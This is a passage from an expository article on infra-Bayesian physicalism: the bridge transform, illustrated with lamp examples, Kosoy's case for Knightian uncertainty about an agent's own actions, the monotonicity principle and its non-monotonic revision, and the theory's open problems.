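With an infinite reward, this method can represent any problem that updateless decision theory covers, but it fails for agents that randomize, because even a tiny chance of contradicting the prediction makes the expected reward infinite. A version with a finite reward is mathematically neater but covers fewer problems. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies the theory to agents that repeatedly face Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and similar cases, and includes a theorem that depends on a condition called pseudocausality.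 Roughly, this condition requires that what an agent would do in situations it never meets doesn't affect what happens to it. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor violates the condition, because an agent that would take both boxes on seeing a full one never sees a full one.

Kosoy says the resulting behavior is more or less that of functional decision theory. However, the agent can reason this way only if someone has written the predictions into the environments or the agent has learned that its world contains them.

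### Physics and computation in one hypothesis

So far, the agent still has fixed channels for actions and observations. Kosoy argues that this arrangement distorts what an agent believes as well as what it can do. An agent like AIXI describes the world in terms of its own observations. If someone throws a towel over its camera, every pixel goes black. Adding the exception "when every pixel goes black, a constant of physics changes" makes a hypothesis only slightly longer, so the agent has to take the exception seriously. Stating the same exception in the language of physics would require a long description of one particular camera.

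In 2021, Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which the agent describes the world from nobody's point of view and then looks for itself in the description. The method has five steps:

1. List what programs might output. A computational universe assigns an output to every program under consideration. Most of these assignments are mathematically false, but the agent doesn't know which, and it need not treat impossible arithmetic differently from any other uncertainty.

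2. Add physics. Each hypothesis comes with its own list of possible physical histories, described in terms of quantum fields, tennis balls or anything else. The hypothesis is a set of distributions over pairs, each made up of a computational universe and a physical history. If a computer is working properly, for instance, the hypothesis pairs each output of a program with histories in which that output appears on the screen.

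3. Work out which programs are running. A function called the bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, a set $\alpha$ of the computational universes that the physical history leaves open. If every member of $\alpha$ agrees about a program's output, the program is running somewhere in that history.

4. Find the agent. The agent knows its own source code, which takes past observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. If a world runs that code on the input "red room", then the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

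5. Choose a policy. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the distributions under which its code follows that policy, and finds the worst expected loss among them. The loss depends on which programs run and what they output. The agent picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss.

Nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the physical world. The theory also handles a world that runs the agent's code in two places, because when the agent supposes a different output, both places get that output. The theory cannot count copies, however. Kosoy defends this with the example of a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. It is hard to say whether such a computer runs one copy of a program or two, and she thinks the question has no answer.

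The last step needs a correction for cases where someone simulates the agent waking up with false memories, so that its code runs on an input that doesn't match its past. If the agent took responsibility for its output in such a case, it could never trust its memory, and so could never learn anything with certainty. Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent suppose a different output only where the world has also run the agent's code on every earlier stage of the remembered history.

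### One program and one lamp

The third step is the most important, and a world with one program illustrates it. The program outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world is a lamp that is on or off. The set $\alpha$ can be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. If it is {0, 1}, the lamp's state doesn't determine the output, and the program isn't running.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) restates the definition of the transform. It takes a hypothesis about outputs and lamps and returns every distribution over triples (output, $\alpha$, lamp) that passes two tests:

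- The output always belongs to $\alpha$.
- Take any rule for replacing outputs, such as "change every output to 1". Apply it to the triples, delete those whose new output is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. What remains must belong to the original hypothesis.

The second test is based on the idea that one may change the output freely as long as the change is consistent with everything the physical world determines. Deleting triples can leave probabilities that add up to less than 1, so each hypothesis contains, along with every distribution, all the incomplete ones formed by lowering its probabilities.

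Suppose first that the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0, and that the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output. The triple (0, {0, 1}, off) would mean that the program isn't running. It fails because changing the output to 1 gives (1, off), which the hypothesis rules out. The triple (0, {0}, off) passes because 1 is outside its $\alpha$, so changing the output to 1 deletes the triple. The program must therefore be running.

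Now suppose the lamp is off whatever the program outputs. Changing the output in (0, {0, 1}, off) again gives (1, off), but this time the hypothesis allows that pair, so the program may not be running.

Finally, suppose that the lamp is on with probability 0.3 if the output is 0 and 0.8 if it is 1:

| Lamp | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
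| Off | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two distributions overlap by 0.5. Only the overlapping part can pass the test with $\alpha$ equal to {0, 1}, so the program is running with probability at least 0.5.

### Why a single distribution fails the same test

Kosoy argues that the method needs Knightian uncertainty because, with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program counts as running. In the example of the lamp that is always off, if the agent is certain that the output is 0, its hypothesis contains (0, off) but not (1, off). The triple (0, {0, 1}, off) then fails, so the program counts as running although the lamp has nothing to do with the program. Kosoy compares this to asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2. An agent that knows the answer will find that answer consistent with only one computational universe, wherever the agent looks.

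Giving each output a probability of one half doesn't help. If the agent put all its probability on triples with $\alpha$ equal to {0, 1}, changing every output to 1 would give (1, off) a probability of 1, but the hypothesis allows (1, off) at most one half. The transform does return some incomplete distributions in which the program isn't running. Their total probability can't exceed that of the less likely output, so it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes sure of the output.

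Counterfactuals also degenerate when the agent has a single distribution over its own actions. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it will take the ten-dollar bill, and that taking the ten has a loss of 1 and taking the five a loss of 2. To evaluate the five, it keeps only the part of its distribution in which it takes the five, which has probability 0.1. The other 0.9 counts as zero loss, as if the agent had reached Nirvana. The five therefore has an expected loss of 0.2 and the ten an expected loss of 0.9, so the agent takes the five. The less likely it considers an action, the better that action looks. If the agent instead has Knightian uncertainty about its own behavior, it has one distribution under which it certainly takes the five and another under which it certainly takes the ten. The five then has the correct loss of 2 and the ten the correct loss of 1.

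The argument has three premises:

1. A program runs in a world only if the physical history would be different if its output were different.
2. To suppose an output, one keeps the distributions that give probability only to that output, and doesn't scale anything up.
3. If the hypothesis is a single distribution that leaves the output uncertain, supposing an output removes some of the probability. If it is certain of the output, supposing the other one removes all of it.

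It follows that an agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own output to compare its options. The third premise is arithmetic. The first is a definition that one may accept or reject, though it fits how people decide whether a machine is calculating something.

A Bayesian would reject the second premise, because conditioning does scale the remaining probabilities up. In the last lamp example, an agent that gives each output some positive probability has conditional probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 for the lamp being on, so it finds the same overlap of 0.5. In the bills example, conditioning gives losses of 2 and 1. Bayesian agents that predict their own actions can therefore do much of what Kosoy's agents do, as long as they are never certain of an action. Her argument shows that her transform needs sets, but not that every model of an agent in its world needs them.

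Sets still have an advantage when an agent knows what it will do, since conditioning on any other action then means dividing zero by zero. They avoid this because the hypothesis about the lamp is a rule that gives a distribution for each output without assigning particular probabilities to the outputs themselves. AIXI treats its actions the same way, as the double bar in Wyeth and Hutter's notation indicates. Knightian uncertainty lets a model that contains the agent share this feature. It also has something in common with Spohn and Levi's view that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its options.

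Kosoy also argues that an agent inside the universe is too small to model all of it, and so must use incomplete hypotheses. This is a good reason for the agent to use sets of probabilities for the rest of the world, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent must have Knightian uncertainty about its own action.

### More computation is never worse

When the lamp is always off, the triples (0, {0, 1}, off) and (0, {0}, off) both pass the test, so the agent can't rule out that the program is running. In general, the transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy explains that a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further programs, for instance in some structure smaller than quantum fields.

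Suppose the program simulates a person in agony, and the agent assigns a loss of 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever the agent does to the lamp, the worst case is still that the program runs, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. Only preferences for more programs to run can affect the agent's choices. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. In the interview, Kosoy calls it the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory.

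The principle conflicts with ordinary human preferences. Most people can imagine a life so bad that it would be better if nobody lived it. For an agent that obeys the principle and cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome and an additional copy of itself can never make things worse, however miserable the copy is. Kosoy and Appel considered several responses, including that people aren't perfect physicalists, that something is wrong with the mathematics, and that one should accept the consequences. They preferred the first but weren't sure of any.

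*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* changes the mathematics by adding a conservative bridge transform to the original, which it calls liberal. The conservative transform starts from the results with the largest sets $\alpha$, where physics settles as little as possible about computations. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis requires it to. For the lamp that is always off, the conservative transform drops (0, {0}, off) and keeps (0, {0, 1}, off), so the simulated person isn't in agony and the loss is 0. Nothing changes for the lamp that shows the output. For the lamp that is on 30% or 80% of the time, the program runs with probability exactly one half, rather than at least one half as under the liberal transform.

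The revision lets the agent have any preferences about which programs run. It keeps the part of the original definition that prevents the agent from being confident of a program's output unless the program is running.

The revision also has a drawback that Kosoy and Appel foresaw in 2021. Suppose someone opens the base of the lamp that is always off and finds a chip whose state matches the program's output. Under the liberal transform, the program might or might not have been running, and the chip shows that it was. Under the conservative transform, the agent was certain that the program wasn't running, and a closer look at the same world shows that the agent was wrong. Kosoy still thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't, and that this limits what anyone could prove about such agents.

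### The price of caution and the missing proofs

Within a set, no distribution is more likely than another. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and has Knightian uncertainty about whether the ten is a worthless forgery. The agent judges each option by its worst case, so it takes the five and never learns whether the ten was real. A Bayesian who thought there was a 1% chance of a forgery would value the ten at $9.90 and take it.

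An infra-Bayesian agent can do the same if the forgery is a separate hypothesis with a prior probability of 1%, since the worst-case rule applies only within each hypothesis. The agent's choice therefore depends on which doubts its designer expresses as probabilities and which as sets, and so does its guarantee. A larger set is more likely to contain the truth, but its worst case is usually worse, so the agent is guaranteed less.

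How much computation such an agent needs depends on its prior, as it does for Bayesian agents. Kosoy says in the interview that some simple cases seem about as hard as their ordinary counterparts, but she calls these results extremely preliminary and says the general question is open.

The physicalist theory is less well supported than infra-Bayesianism as a whole. Kosoy and Appel's original article proves properties of the bridge transform but no bounds on how much an agent would lose while learning. Kosoy expects that simple bounds can be proved. For example, if the agent can find out which universe it is in through an experiment that does it little harm, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The rule about false memories is meant to make such proofs possible, so it remains tentative until someone finds them. Kosoy and Appel also want a prior that favors simple hypotheses,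 but they don't define one.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* claims that the theory handles embedded agency "by default" because its agents have no Cartesian boundary. The agents have no boundary in physical space, but whoever writes an agent's code still supplies a fixed list of its possible actions and observations. Critch's point about functional decision theory therefore also applies to this theory.

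This is enough for an exact twin, which runs the same code as the agent. Every computational universe therefore assigns them the same action when they get the same input. An approximate copy is a different program, with its own entry in each computational universe. Whether the copy's output changes when the agent imagines acting differently depends on which combinations of outputs the hypothesis allows. The agent has to get the allowed combinations from its prior or from experience, and experience includes only the actions the two programs actually take.
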